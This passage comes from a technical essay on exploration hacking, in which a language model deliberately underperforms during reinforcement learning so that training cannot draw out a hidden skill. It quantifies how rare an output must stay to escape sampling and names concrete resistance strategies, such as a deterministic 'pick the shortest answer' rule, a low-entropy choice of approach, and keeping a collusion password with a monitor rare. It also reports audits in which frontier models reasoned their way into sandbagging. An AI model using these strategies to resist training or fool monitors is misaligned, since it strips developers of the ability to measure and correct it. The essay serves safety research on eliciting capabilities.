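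Partial rewards also restore the signal in GRPO, since any difference in reward within the group produces nonzero advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so one sample that earns 0.1 among zeros gets the same advantage, √(n − 1), as one that earns 1.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this on a real language model in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They wrote families of programming puzzles in an invented language, so that no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining. On one family, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each. GRPO made no progress when it rewarded only complete solutions. When it rewarded the share of tests passed, the model improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with the rate of complete solutions still below 0.01%.

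The researchers then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, starting from the partly trained model. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the problems, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%. The number of samples may help explain the jump. Each step drew 16 samples for each of 48 prompts, or about 346,000 samples over 450 steps. Even if only one sample in 10,000 were a complete solution, GRPO would have had dozens to learn from. Storing successful solutions and adding them to later groups for the same prompt made the jump happen earlier, although the model then took longer to reach its final level.

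The recipe did not work on a harder family, where the partial reward rose modestly before stalling and the model never produced a complete solution.

### Learning from other prompts

Training on hits from some prompts can also raise p on others. In the last section's hypothetical round, 683,000 samples produced about seven hits, nearly all on 71 prompts where suppression was weak. If training on those hits raised p on the remaining prompts from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, the next round would produce about 68 hits there instead of practically none.

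Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested nine pairs of obstacle and tool in the puzzle world, and models usually learned to switch tools on all of them or none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the pairs, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit from the other obstacles, which was to try the other tool after repeated failure. All nine pairs share one simple structure, which probably makes transfer unusually easy.

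Sun and colleagues found that transfer between harder tasks was much more selective. They tried to reach the same puzzle family by training on easier families first. Starting with pattern-matching puzzles led to near-complete mastery, but starting with number-comparison puzzles of similar difficulty failed. The target puzzles involve deciding whether a sequence contains a given pattern, so the pattern-matching puzzles taught the model something it could reuse. In another experiment, they trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls. It could then combine skills it had practised separately, solving 60–70% of some new combinations, but it solved almost no problems that needed a different kind of solution.

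*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a theoretical account of training on tasks of mixed length, where the policy masters short tasks first and then longer ones. If the next length is much harder, the reward on tasks of that length stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. A flat reward curve can therefore precede success, and the developer can't tell from the curve alone how long to wait.

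### Do ordinary models get beyond their starting point?

Researchers have argued since 2025 over whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. The dispute concerns models with no known motive to resist, trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k samples is correct. For a single problem, the probability of at least one correct sample is again given by the hit formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

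Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the argument with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared the pass@k of trained models and their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, for k up to 1,024. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In one of their own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Drawing 32 samples per prompt during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the starting model still did better at large k.

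A model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer. To check for this, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The starting model had reached the right answer on 25 of these problems, and for 24 of those 25 it had written at least one valid solution, so guessing explains little of its lead on them.

They conclude that the starting model bounds what the trained one can do, which goes further than their measurements. Even 1,024 failed samples can't distinguish a problem with p = 10⁻⁵ from an impossible one, and their comparison of how solutions were worded used samples from only two problems. The results do fit the arithmetic of the previous sections, since a run with 8 to 32 samples per prompt mostly reinforces solutions that would also appear in a few hundred samples. Training on a stronger model's solutions, which are off-policy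 data, raised pass@k at every k they tested.

One reply was to train for longer. ProRL (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended training to thousands of steps, and Sun and colleagues cite it as showing gains beyond the starting model on visual puzzles made of letters. ProRL's scores eventually levelled off. To test much larger groups of samples, a follow-up, *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), took a 1.5-billion-parameter model after 3,000 steps of ProRL and continued training with either 16 or 512 samples per prompt.

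| Continued training | Hours | Samples drawn | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 per prompt | 134 | 10.4 million | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 per prompt | 123 | 14.1 million | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 512 per prompt | 174 | 20.0 million | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

Larger groups used the hardware more efficiently, so they produced more samples per hour. They also wasted a smaller share of those samples, with 62% coming from groups that had both right and wrong answers, compared with 41% for groups of 16. The formula explains the direction of this change, since a problem with p = 1% gives at least one hit in 15% of groups of 16 and in over 99% of groups of 512.

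Liu and colleagues argue that small groups have another drawback, because an update can take probability away from correct outputs that were not sampled. In their simulation of single-token answers, this loss disappeared when the groups were large enough. But about 8% of the possible answers in that simulation were correct, so the result is weak evidence about an output with a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled.

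Larger groups raised pass@1 by only one to two points. These gains show that a stalled run can start improving again, but they don't show that the model can solve problems it could not solve before. On some benchmarks neither group size brought consistent gains, and the researchers suggest that 512 samples may be too few for the harder problems. A group of 512 can reach outputs 32 times rarer than a group of 16 can, but an output with probability 10⁻⁶ per sample would still appear in only about one group in 2,000.

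### The 2026 results

Trained models can do worse at large k even while they learn to solve new problems, because they can lose the ability to solve others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,500 mathematics problems with 8 samples per prompt. They followed the problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of these early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. Some of these gains and losses are due to chance, since a problem with p = 1/256 has a 37% chance of being failed in all 256 attempts, and the researchers analyse this noise separately.

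Their explanation is that most updates go to problems the model can already solve within 256 samples. If even one of 8 samples is correct, p is probably high enough that 256 samples would almost certainly include a correct one. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it still concentrates the policy on a few favoured solutions. On two harder benchmarks, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

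So they also trained only on problems with no success in 8 samples, and pass@256 rose above the starting model's on both of the harder benchmarks. Standard GRPO would learn nothing from a group of samples that are all wrong. Their method still gives each wrong answer in such a group a negative weight, which shifts probability from the sampled mistakes to other outputs.

This allows learning without a hit, but it probably raises the probability of very rare outputs only slightly. If the freed probability were spread proportionally over everything else, halving the probability of all misses would only about double a very small p. Lifting p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² would mean removing 99.99% of the probability of the misses. Chen, Zheng and colleagues recommend a related method that concentrates updates on problems with few or no successes. It matched or beat the starting model's pass@256 on all four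 of their benchmarks. Three of the differences were under half a percentage point, and the fourth was a rise from 53.3% to 63.3% on a 30-problem competition set, a difference of three problems.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) argues that some loss is unavoidable. It treats a policy as a mixture of strategies shared across problems. Suppose strategy A solves 90 of 100 problems, strategy B solves the other 10, and the policy uses A 80% of the time. Pass@1 is 74%, and pass@100 is almost 100%. If training raises the use of A to 99.9%, pass@1 rises to 90%, but the chance of solving any given problem of B's in 100 attempts drops to under 10%, and pass@100 falls to about 91%. Liu proves that when each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy solves, every gain in pass@1 lowers the chance of success on at least one problem. The loss is avoidable if one strategy is at least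 as good as the others on every problem.

The theorem assumes a fixed list of strategies with fixed success rates, so it cannot describe a model that learns a new strategy. Like the idealised expert iteration above, it also assumes unlimited samples, so even a strategy the model uses one time in a million is sampled and rewarded. Its claim that reinforcement learning cannot widen what a model can solve therefore depends heavily on these assumptions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes the narrower claim that, without outside exploration, such training mainly reweights what the model already samples.

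The puzzles that Sun and colleagues trained a model to solve are the best counterexample to a strict limit on what training can reach, though the training needed partial rewards or a related task to succeed. Losses matter as much as gains to a developer looking for a rare output, because ordinary reinforcement learning can put an output that the starting model gave once in a few hundred samples out of reach. A capability test should therefore sample from the model both before and after the training.

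## Can a model keep an output rare enough to escape sampling?

The arithmetic so far applies to any rare output, whatever the cause. A model that suppresses an output on purpose has to keep it rare for a whole training run without remembering its other samples. Whether it can depends on how reliably it must avoid the output and what kind of output it is.

A run of 500 steps with 64 prompts per step and 8 samples per prompt produces 256,000 samples. Jang and colleagues used groups of 8 and about 500 steps in several of their experiments, but the 64 prompts are an assumption. For the expected number of hits over the run to be less than one, the model's average hit probability p must be below 1/256,000, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶. At that threshold, as with a single batch, there is still a 63% chance of at least one hit. Reducing the chance to 5% requires p near 2 × 10⁻⁷, or one in five million. The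 table adds two of the longer runs from earlier sections.

| Samples in the run | p for one expected hit | p for a 5% chance of any hit | p for a 1% chance of any hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256,000 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3.4 million (Uesato and colleagues, five rounds) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 20 million (the longest BroRL run) | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

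In these figures, a single hit counts as a failure for the model, which may be too strict. In Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle world, only about one in ten runs with ten expected successes learned the rewarded behaviour. If a model could produce ten hits in 256,000 samples without learning the rewarded behaviour, it would only need to keep p below 4 × 10⁻⁵.

### Slips, accidents and repeated decisions

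A suppressing model can produce a hit when it slips, meaning it fails to hold back and does the task as well as it can. If it normally succeeds half the time, slipping once in every 128,000 samples gives one expected hit over the run. If it normally succeeds only 1% of the time, it can slip once in every 2,560 samples for the same result. A model can therefore slip much more often when hiding an unreliable ability, because most of its slips fail anyway.

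A model can also produce a rewarded output by accident while trying to avoid one. A random guess on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time, whereas nobody writes a working attack on an operating system by chance.

Length can help or hurt a model in keeping an output rare, depending on how the choices in the output affect each other. If a hit requires ten independent choices, each with probability 0.1, the whole output has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. A run of 256,000 samples then has about a one in 39,000 chance of containing it, although no single choice was especially rare. But the choices in a text are seldom independent. A model that has begun to describe a security flaw will probably go on describing it. If the first choice has a probability of 0.1 and each of the other nine has a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones, the output's probability is 3.9%, and the run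 would contain about 9,900 hits.

Repeated decisions have the opposite effect. Suppose a long task gives the model a hundred chances to use the flaw, and it has to decline every one. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping each time, about one sample in 10,000 contains a slip, or roughly 26 over the run. If every slip led to a successful attack, the model would need an error rate below 4 × 10⁻⁸ per decision to keep the expected number of successful attacks below one.

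Writing a long chain of reasoning before answering could make it easier or harder for a model to suppress an output, and it is unclear which effect is larger. Each line of reasoning is another chance to start toward the good answer by mistake. But the scorer usually sees only the final output, so the model can still notice the mistake and change course before it answers. Redwood Research expects long reasoning to make exploration hacking harder to prevent, and even harder if future models reason internally instead of in text.

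### Known secrets that are easy to leave out

In their analysis for Redwood Research, Shlegeris and Stastny write that suppression is easy when the model already knows which action would earn more reward, and that action is different enough from the low-reward ones that even a lot of randomness in sampling won't produce it. The secret security flaw meets both conditions.

Suppose a developer trains one model to produce attacks that a monitor model fails to flag, and the two models collude through a shared password that signals the monitor to stay silent. The developer hopes training will reveal the password, since using it would earn high reward, but the attacking model can resist by never writing it. The password must therefore be something the model is very unlikely to write by chance. A phrase that appears by chance in one output in 10,000 would appear about 26 times in 256,000 samples,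 and training would reinforce it.

The other example is a sabotage evaluation, in which the developer asks a model to play the attacker to find out how much damage it could do. Serious sabotage takes a plan of several steps, which the model has to follow in separate contexts that share no information. A model might be able to think of such a plan and still not follow it. It is very unlikely to succeed by accident, because following the plan in one context achieves little unless the model also follows it in the others.

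In all three cases the model has to recognise one thing and leave it out. It can do everything else normally, without faking incompetence. It also doesn't have to calculate how many samples the developer will draw, because any low enough probability of producing the output will do, and a lower one is never worse for the model.

### Unknown answers and near misses

Suppression is harder when the model can't predict which actions would earn the reward, because it may take one by accident and training will reinforce it. Redwood Research describes a "low entropy" strategy that avoids this. Suppose a research problem has ten plausible approaches and the model can't predict which is best. It picks one arbitrarily and uses it every time, so training never reveals how the other nine compare.

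This strategy can stop a model from acquiring a skill, but it can't hide knowledge that the model never had. The model has a one in ten chance of settling on the best of the ten approaches, and it has to keep nine alternatives rare instead of one. Their combined probability must stay below about 4 × 10⁻⁶ for the expected number of departures in the run to be less than one. From outside, such a model would look much like an ordinary one whose range of approaches had narrowed during training.

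Good outputs are also hard to suppress when they are close to bad ones. If a program is correct except for one comparison operator, everything the model wrote before that operator makes the right one likely, yet the model must give it a probability of only a few in a million. Since training on a mediocre output can make a similar, better one more likely, the model would have to avoid some mediocre outputs as well as the best ones. This would lower its reward further and leave it with fewer plausible ways to fail.

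Outputs vary gradually in quality on many of the tasks where developers most want good performance, such as proposing research ideas, writing code and writing arguments. The best version of an answer on these tasks shares most of its text with the second best.

### What produces slips

Brown, Kirch and colleagues give a fuller list of causes in a September 2026 analysis that grew out of their experiments with AI debate, in which two models argue before a judge. They describe five stages through which reinforcement learning removes an unwanted behaviour. Slips belong to the stage they call execution failure, which is any departure from the behaviour on an input that would normally bring it out. The behaviour can also survive because a later stage breaks down.

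Fuzzy boundaries are one reason a suppressed output can still appear in the samples. A model that suppresses only some of its abilities has to classify every prompt as one to hold back on or not. A question about viruses in general may or may not count as a question about weapons. If the model misclassifies 1% of the relevant prompts and succeeds half the time on those, the run of 256,000 samples would contain about 1,280 hits. Even one misclassified prompt out of the run's 32,000 would yield about four hits, if the model makes the same mistake in all eight samples. Sharp boundaries, such as a specific password, cause almost no errors of this kind.

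A second cause is limited capability. A model may try to underperform but misjudge cases, carry out its strategy sloppily or reveal its intent. When Brown and colleagues prompted debaters to underperform on health questions, the debaters often gave away their reasons for choosing wrong answers, and the judge noticed and penalised them. More capable models should make fewer such mistakes, so slips among current models may be weak evidence about future ones.

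The strategy itself can also be difficult to carry out. To pick a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test, a model must find out which answers are wrong, which usually means working out the right one. The right answer is then present in its reasoning or internal computation and may come out by mistake. A fixed rule such as "always pick answer A" avoids this risk because the model can follow it without thinking about the question.

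A model that follows a fixed rule needs to make departures from the rule rare, whether or not its answers are right. If the correct answers are evenly spread over four options, a model that always picks A is right on about a quarter of the questions. But all eight samples for a given question get the same reward, so they give GRPO no training signal. Jang and colleagues trained models to follow rules of both kinds, and the next section reports the results.

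A model that understands how its training works could choose a rule that is easy to follow. It could also hold back only when it has to, which Brown and colleagues list as another advantage of this understanding. But to hold back selectively, the model has to make more judgements about which prompts require it.

They also warn that developers who try to catch the behaviour and train it away may instead reward a subtler version, if the scorer penalises clumsy underperformance because it looks suspicious. Fewer visible slips could then mean either that the model has stopped suppressing outputs or that it has become better at it.

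### How strong are the two cases?

Language models assign almost every possible text a probability far below a few in a million, the error rate required here. To stay below that threshold, a model that can recognise the secret needs only a stable tendency to leave it out. It doesn't need to remember earlier samples, because the same weights produce the same tendency each time. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) reports that some frontier models can hold an instructed action at very low rates through visible reasoning. Greater capability should help with most of the causes of slips that Brown and colleagues list.

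The opposing argument is that the model has to suppress the output in nearly every one of 256,000 samples, while training can use any failure. Developers have also put a great deal of effort into training the model to give good answers. A suppressing model has to override that habit at every relevant point, often while its own reasoning is leading toward the right answer. It can't see a slip in another sample and correct for it, and by the next step the update may already have made another slip more likely. Useful work also has few clear boundaries for it to rely on. On this view, the difficulty lies mostly in carrying out the intention to underperform.

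Redwood Research says it is highly uncertain about the overall difficulty of preventing deliberate underperformance. It expects training to remove the behavior easily in some domains and sees little hope of preventing it in others.

Much of the disagreement goes away once the target output is specified. The argument that suppression is easy is convincing for a password or an unpublished security flaw, where more sampling of the same kind would probably never help. It is weaker for tasks with graded quality, where the model would have to fail in a controlled way thousands of times. Tests of dangerous knowledge fall between the two. The model may know the answers, but each multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so the right one differs from the wrong ones by only one token. The model's best chance of suppressing the right answers is probably to follow a simple rule that doesn't require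 close analysis of the questions.

### Would today's models try?

All of this concerns what a model could do if it tried to suppress an output. Jang and colleagues also examined whether frontier models show any sign of trying. They break exploration hacking into five components, each dependent on the ones before it: the model must recognise that it is in reinforcement learning, tend to reason strategically about that, work out an effective strategy, act on it, and keep acting on it under training.

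Their audit supplied some of these components and observed whether the model added the rest. It had three levels of help.

- With minimal help, the prompt said only that the model was in reinforcement learning and that its scores would drive updates to its weights.
- With partial help, the prompt also encouraged the model to think about its control over its own exploration.
- With full help, the prompt also supplied the strategy of deliberately underperforming, so the model only had to act on it.

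A control condition left out the training context. The researchers did not train any of the audited models, so the results show how often models reasoned and acted this way in single attempts, but not whether the behaviour would persist through a training run.

Eleven models answered questions from two tests of hazardous knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical laboratory work. In a separate task, models had to choose the best of four programs for detecting harmful content, after the prompt had given them a persona that regards AI safety measures as an obstacle to progress. In all three, another language model classified each response after reading it and the reasoning behind it. It classified a response as exploration hacking only if the model underperformed on purpose, mainly to avoid an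 update to its weights. If the model underperformed to avoid helping someone do harm, it classified the response as sandbagging.

In another experiment, the prompt was neutral and the information about training was in files the models could find and read. Twelve models each took the virology test 20 times at each level of help. The table shows the average share of responses classified as exploration hacking.

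| Test | Minimal help | Partial help | Full help |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, information in the prompt | 0.2% | 0.2% | 7.1% |
| VCT, information in the prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Choice of program, short persona | 1.7% | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| VCT, information in files | 17.9% | 18.8% | 23.3% |

When the information came in the prompt, models almost never suppressed their answers in this sense unless the prompt told them to. Even the 7.1% partly reflects obedience, since full help includes an instruction to underperform. Models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. With full help, accuracy on the tests of hazardous knowledge fell by up to about 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the program-choice task, some of Gemini 3.0 Pro's high rate came from the model openly playing the role the prompt assigned.

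With a longer, more elaborate persona, exploration hacking was less common with full help (4.0%) than with partial help (10.3%). Jang and colleagues suggest that the longer text made models doubt that they were in training. Rates like these therefore depend on whether a model believes the scenario, which might be more believable in a real training run.

Classifying responses by motive is also of limited use to a developer, because the scorer doesn't receive the right answer whatever the motive. On WMDP with full help, average accuracy fell by 14.6 points, about twice the rate of exploration hacking, because many other responses withheld answers for safety reasons or refused. The motives can also overlap. In one published response, Claude Opus 4 decided to answer incorrectly so that training would not strengthen its knowledge of viral vectors, citing the possible misuse of that knowledge.

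An attempt at suppression can fail when the model doesn't work out the right answer, because it then cannot reliably avoid giving it. In another response, to a virology question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that it should avoid reinforcing dangerous knowledge, declined to analyse the statements one by one, and chose option C, which was correct.

### Reasoning without acting

When models found the information in files, the rate with minimal help on the virology test was 17.9%, compared with 0.0% when the information was in the prompt. Jang and colleagues call the rates with files "somewhat higher", which understates this change. The gap has more than one possible cause, because the two experiments used slightly different sets of models and the files also gave a pass mark of 70%. Still, it suggests that audits that state everything in the prompt may underestimate how models respond to the same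 information when they find it while working.

Jang and colleagues counted how often a model read the files, reasoned strategically about them and acted on that reasoning, to find where the process broke down. With full help, Claude Opus 4.5 read the files in 65% of trials and reasoned strategically in 45%, but deliberately underperformed in only 5%. Many models showed a similar gap. The researchers conclude that many models can already reason this way, so the bottleneck is acting on the reasoning.

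That conclusion describes most but not all of the models. Claude Sonnet 4 underperformed in 80% of its trials with minimal help, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate ranged from 40% to 85% across the three levels. With 12 models and 20 trials each, an average of 17.9% corresponds to 43 responses out of 240, and these two models account for at least 24 of the 43. In this setting, they evidently had little trouble acting on their reasoning.

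Even the highest of these rates is far too low to resist training. If a model underperforms in 85% of its samples, a group of eight has a 73% chance of containing at least one honest answer, which would stand out from the rest if it were correct. Jang and colleagues also note that exploration hacking works only if the model underperforms consistently. An audit of this size could not show that a model was consistent enough. A model that underperformed in all 20 trials might still answer honestly as often as 14% of the time, at 95% confidence. Showing that its hit probability was below 2 × 10⁻⁷ would take about 15 million samples without a hit.

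The models named in this audit now have successors, and the tendency to reason about training may be changing. Forkast, a news site, reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes more verbalised "metagaming" (reasoning about the test or the training process instead of the task) on evaluation and training tasks than in GPT-5.5. Metagaming is closest to the early components in Jang and colleagues' list, and a model can do it without suppressing anything.

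## What happened when models trained to underperform were put through reinforcement learning?

None of the models in that audit was shown to underperform consistently enough to resist training. To study such resistance, researchers train a model to underperform, which makes it a "locked" model, then use reinforcement learning to reward good answers and see whether its score rises. Jang and colleagues set four requirements for this test. The same training must raise an ordinary model's score, so that a lack of improvement in the locked model can be attributed to resistance rather than a broken set-up. The locked model must still have the hidden skill, it must do unrelated tasks as well as before, and its failures should be hard to tell from genuine ones.

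Reinforcement learning usually recovered the hidden skill in the main study from 2024, but often did not in experiments from 2025 and 2026. The models in the later experiments failed their tasks in a different way, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, each model imitated a much weaker one. In the programming experiments, a Deepseek model with 7 billion parameters imitated Pythia-1B, which has about one billion. The researchers then tried to recover the skill without using the password.

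One set of experiments trained the model without good answers to imitate, using only right-or-wrong marks on its own attempts. Each round of expert iteration sampled one attempt at each of 640 problems, kept the best 64 (choosing at random among ties) and fine-tuned the model on those. Fifty rounds took 32,000 samples. The experiments also tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two outputs. DPO ran for twelve rounds, each with two attempts at each of 1,100 problems, for a total of 26,400 samples.

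Expert iteration and repeated DPO recovered most of the lost performance on programming and on writing critiques, which explain why a program is wrong. Both methods did worse on a set of mathematics problems. Greenblatt and colleagues explain that Pythia-1B is very bad at mathematics, so a model that imitates it seldom writes a correct solution for training to reinforce.

Training can work even if the locked model rarely solves a problem at first. Suppose it solves 1% of them. The first 640 attempts then include about six correct programs, which make up about a tenth of the 64 that the researchers keep. If the model learns to solve problems at that rate, the next round yields about 64 correct programs, enough to fill the whole training set. Keeping the best tenth can raise the share of correct programs at most tenfold per round, but two such increases are enough to go from 1% to 100%. If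 the model solves no problems, the researchers keep 64 wrong programs chosen at random.

As a control, Greenblatt and colleagues trained some models to underperform by producing tokens from a fixed random distribution. The output was practically never a working program, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reinforce. Yet fine-tuning on correct examples restored the skill almost as efficiently as it did in the other models. This suggests that the skill was still there, and that reinforcement learning failed because the models never sampled working programs.

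The recovery may not have come entirely from rewarded samples. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning a locked model on the weak model's own answers, without selecting for correctness, slightly raised its accuracy. Greenblatt and colleagues doubt that this effect explains their results, because reinforcement learning also worked well on tasks where it was absent.

The bigger reservation is that these models copied the weak model's right answers along with its mistakes, rather than avoiding right answers, so their hit probability p matched the weak model's. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a real model with a hidden capability might explore less than these models did and leave reinforcement learning with no signal. Their experiments therefore show that training can build on a modest supply of hits, but provide little evidence about a model that tries not to produce any.

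### Underperforming on instruction and by habit

Jang and colleagues built models that follow a strategy for underperforming. They worked with Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that reasons in text before it answers. Some of the experiments first appeared in a 2025 workshop paper by Braun, Jang and colleagues, *Resisting RL Elicitation of Biosecurity Capabilities*.

One task was KernelBench, in which a model writes kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, to speed up parts of a neural network. The researchers compared a model prompted to write plausible but incorrect kernels with one trained to do so by reinforcement learning. Both then went through GRPO with groups of eight and a reward mainly for correct kernels. The prompted model returned to the original model's level within 100 steps, while the trained model stayed well below that level for more than 500.

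Adding examples of subtly wrong kernels to the prompt made the prompted model much more resistant. It ended training with a reward of 0.374 when it had no examples, 0.135 with one and 0.094 with three. These results make Jang and colleagues' conclusion that robust resistance requires fine-tuning less certain. They write that no prompted model was as robust as the fine-tuned one, but the caption to their plot describes both the three-example model and the fine-tuned one as staying well below the original level for over 500 steps.

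Examples did not help on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 realistic programming tasks. The table shows the share of problems solved by models prompted to fail as GRPO training went on. Without that prompt, the same model solves about 50%.

| Examples in the prompt | Before training | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | After 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 10.3% | 13.6% | 16.9% |
| One | 5.3% | 8.1% | 13.5% | 17.2% |
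| Three | 11.0% | 14.8% | 16.3% | 21.4% |

Jang and colleagues count all three as failures to resist. The scores were still rising after 150 steps, when training ended, but none had reached half the normal level, so a developer who stopped there would have badly underestimated the model.

The KernelBench results fit the 1/n account well. Plots by Braun and colleagues show that it took only about 80 steps of reinforcement learning to teach the model to underperform, and that more than 500 steps then failed to reverse this. Wrong kernels that compile are easy to sample, so the first stage could reward them often. The second stage needed correct kernels, which are unlikely to arise by chance and which the model had just learned to avoid.

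The published results do not include the number of correct kernels the model wrote during training, so its hit probability is unknown. It may have been higher than the previous section's figure of a few in a million, which was based on 64 prompts per step. With one group of eight samples per step, 500 steps would produce 4,000 samples, and the expected number of hits would be below one for any hit probability under 1 in 4,000.

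### Two ways of failing a multiple-choice test

WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the hazardous-knowledge test described earlier, has 1,273 questions with four options each. Braun and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-14B to pick a wrong answer and another to pick the answer with the fewest characters. The shortest answer is correct on 25% of the questions, the same rate as random guessing.

Both models were then trained with GRPO to answer correctly, using groups of four sampled answers per prompt. The wrong-answer model's accuracy rose from 25% to over 50%, while the shortest-answer model's stayed at about 25% in plots that extend to 800 steps.

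One published reasoning trace, which Braun and colleagues label "unlocked", suggests how the wrong-answer strategy failed. The model reasons that it has to answer incorrectly, works out that A is correct, decides to pick D, and then answers A. If the trace comes from after the training, as the label implies, the training changed the model's answer but not its stated plan. This is a single example, but it shows that the strategy is weak because the model has to find the right answer first.

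Jang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to determinism. A model that always picks the shortest answer produces only groups with identical rewards, which give GRPO no signal. This explanation is correct but incomplete, because GRPO needs groups in which some samples are right and others wrong, and varied answers don't guarantee that. A model that always chose at random among the three wrong options would also give GRPO no signal, since every sample would earn zero reward.

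The table gives the chance of such a mixed group for five invented models, assuming that each model draws its samples for a question independently and that the shortest option is right on a quarter of the questions.

| What the model does | Accuracy | Mixed groups, n = 4 | Mixed groups, n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks any option at random | 25% | 68% | 90% |
| Always picks the shortest | 25% | 0% | 0% |
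| Picks the shortest 80% of the time, otherwise another option at random | 25% | 33% | 53% |
| Picks the shortest 80% of the time, otherwise the right answer | 40% | 44% | 62% |
| Picks a wrong answer 95% of the time, otherwise the right one | 5% | 19% | 34% |

The first two models have the same accuracy, yet one gives GRPO a signal in most groups and the other never does. In the shortest-answer result, a quarter of the samples earned full reward, but training did not improve the model. This is consistent with the 1/n account because the average hides a split between questions, with the hit probability on any one question close to either 1 or 0. When the shortest answer is wrong, the right answer is a suppressed output and the usual limit applies. When the shortest answer is right, every sample succeeds, so the advantages are all zero, as they are when every sample fails.

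Rejection sampling would probably do worse than GRPO against this strategy. It would keep the samples from the quarter of questions where the shortest option happened to be correct. The model chose the shortest option in all of those samples, so fine-tuning on them would strengthen the rule.

### What the 95% and 80% figures can mean

Jang and colleagues stress that the shortest-answer strategy held even though the model followed it only 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the wrong-answer strategy. The other published numbers don't support reading these figures as slip rates of 20% and 5%, because a model that answers wrongly 95% of the time has an accuracy of 5%, and the wrong-answer model started at 25%.

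Mistakes could explain part of the gap, because a model that misjudges which answer is right will sometimes pick it while trying to be wrong. If the model misjudged half of the questions and always chose at random among the options it believed to be wrong, its accuracy would be about 17%, still short of 25%. The researchers describe the percentages only as how reliably the model follows its strategy. They may have measured the model's stated intention, or used different questions.

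For the wrong-answer model, the exact accuracy hardly matters. Even at 5%, 500 steps with a single group of four per step would include about 100 right answers. In Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle world, 80 successful groups were enough for nine runs in ten to learn. The two settings are very different, but a model that produces right answers this often is not suppressing them in the sense of the 1/n account, so it is no surprise that training recovered its skill.

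If the shortest-answer model had followed its rule in only 80% of its samples, and had answered honestly and correctly in the rest, its accuracy would have been 40%. Its accuracy stayed near 25%, so if it did depart from the rule that often, those answers were little better than guesses. Perhaps it miscounted the characters and picked the second-shortest option. Such a model would still produce mixed groups a third of the time with n = 4, but its departures would earn the same average reward as following the rule, so training would do little to reinforce them over the rule.

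If this reading is correct, the model resisted because its responses that broke the rule succeeded no more often than those that followed it, not because its rewards never differed. Only honest attempts at the question could have changed the model, and those may have been very rare. On this view, the 1/n limit applies to honest attempts, and the 80% figure doesn't measure how often they occurred.

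### Groups of four and groups of eight

Braun and colleagues also ran the WMDP-Bio training with groups of eight, which is the closest these experiments come to directly testing whether a larger n defeats suppression. Learning sped up overall, and the wrong-answer model again recovered. The shortest-answer model still kept underperforming in most runs, with accuracy staying near 25% for long periods. In one case, its accuracy began to rise after roughly 500 steps.

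The faster learning matches the arithmetic. Doubling the group size raises the share of mixed groups from 68% to 90% for a model that answers at random. For a model that rarely makes an honest attempt, it nearly doubles the chance that a group contains one. Each success then has a somewhat smaller effect on the averaged update, 0.33 instead of 0.43 by the earlier formula, so the expected effect per question grows by about half.

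But group size may not be the cause. The researchers changed the group size and kept the other settings, but did not state how many questions each step used. If that number stayed the same, each step with groups of eight drew twice as many samples, so training would progress somewhat faster per step even if grouping made no difference.

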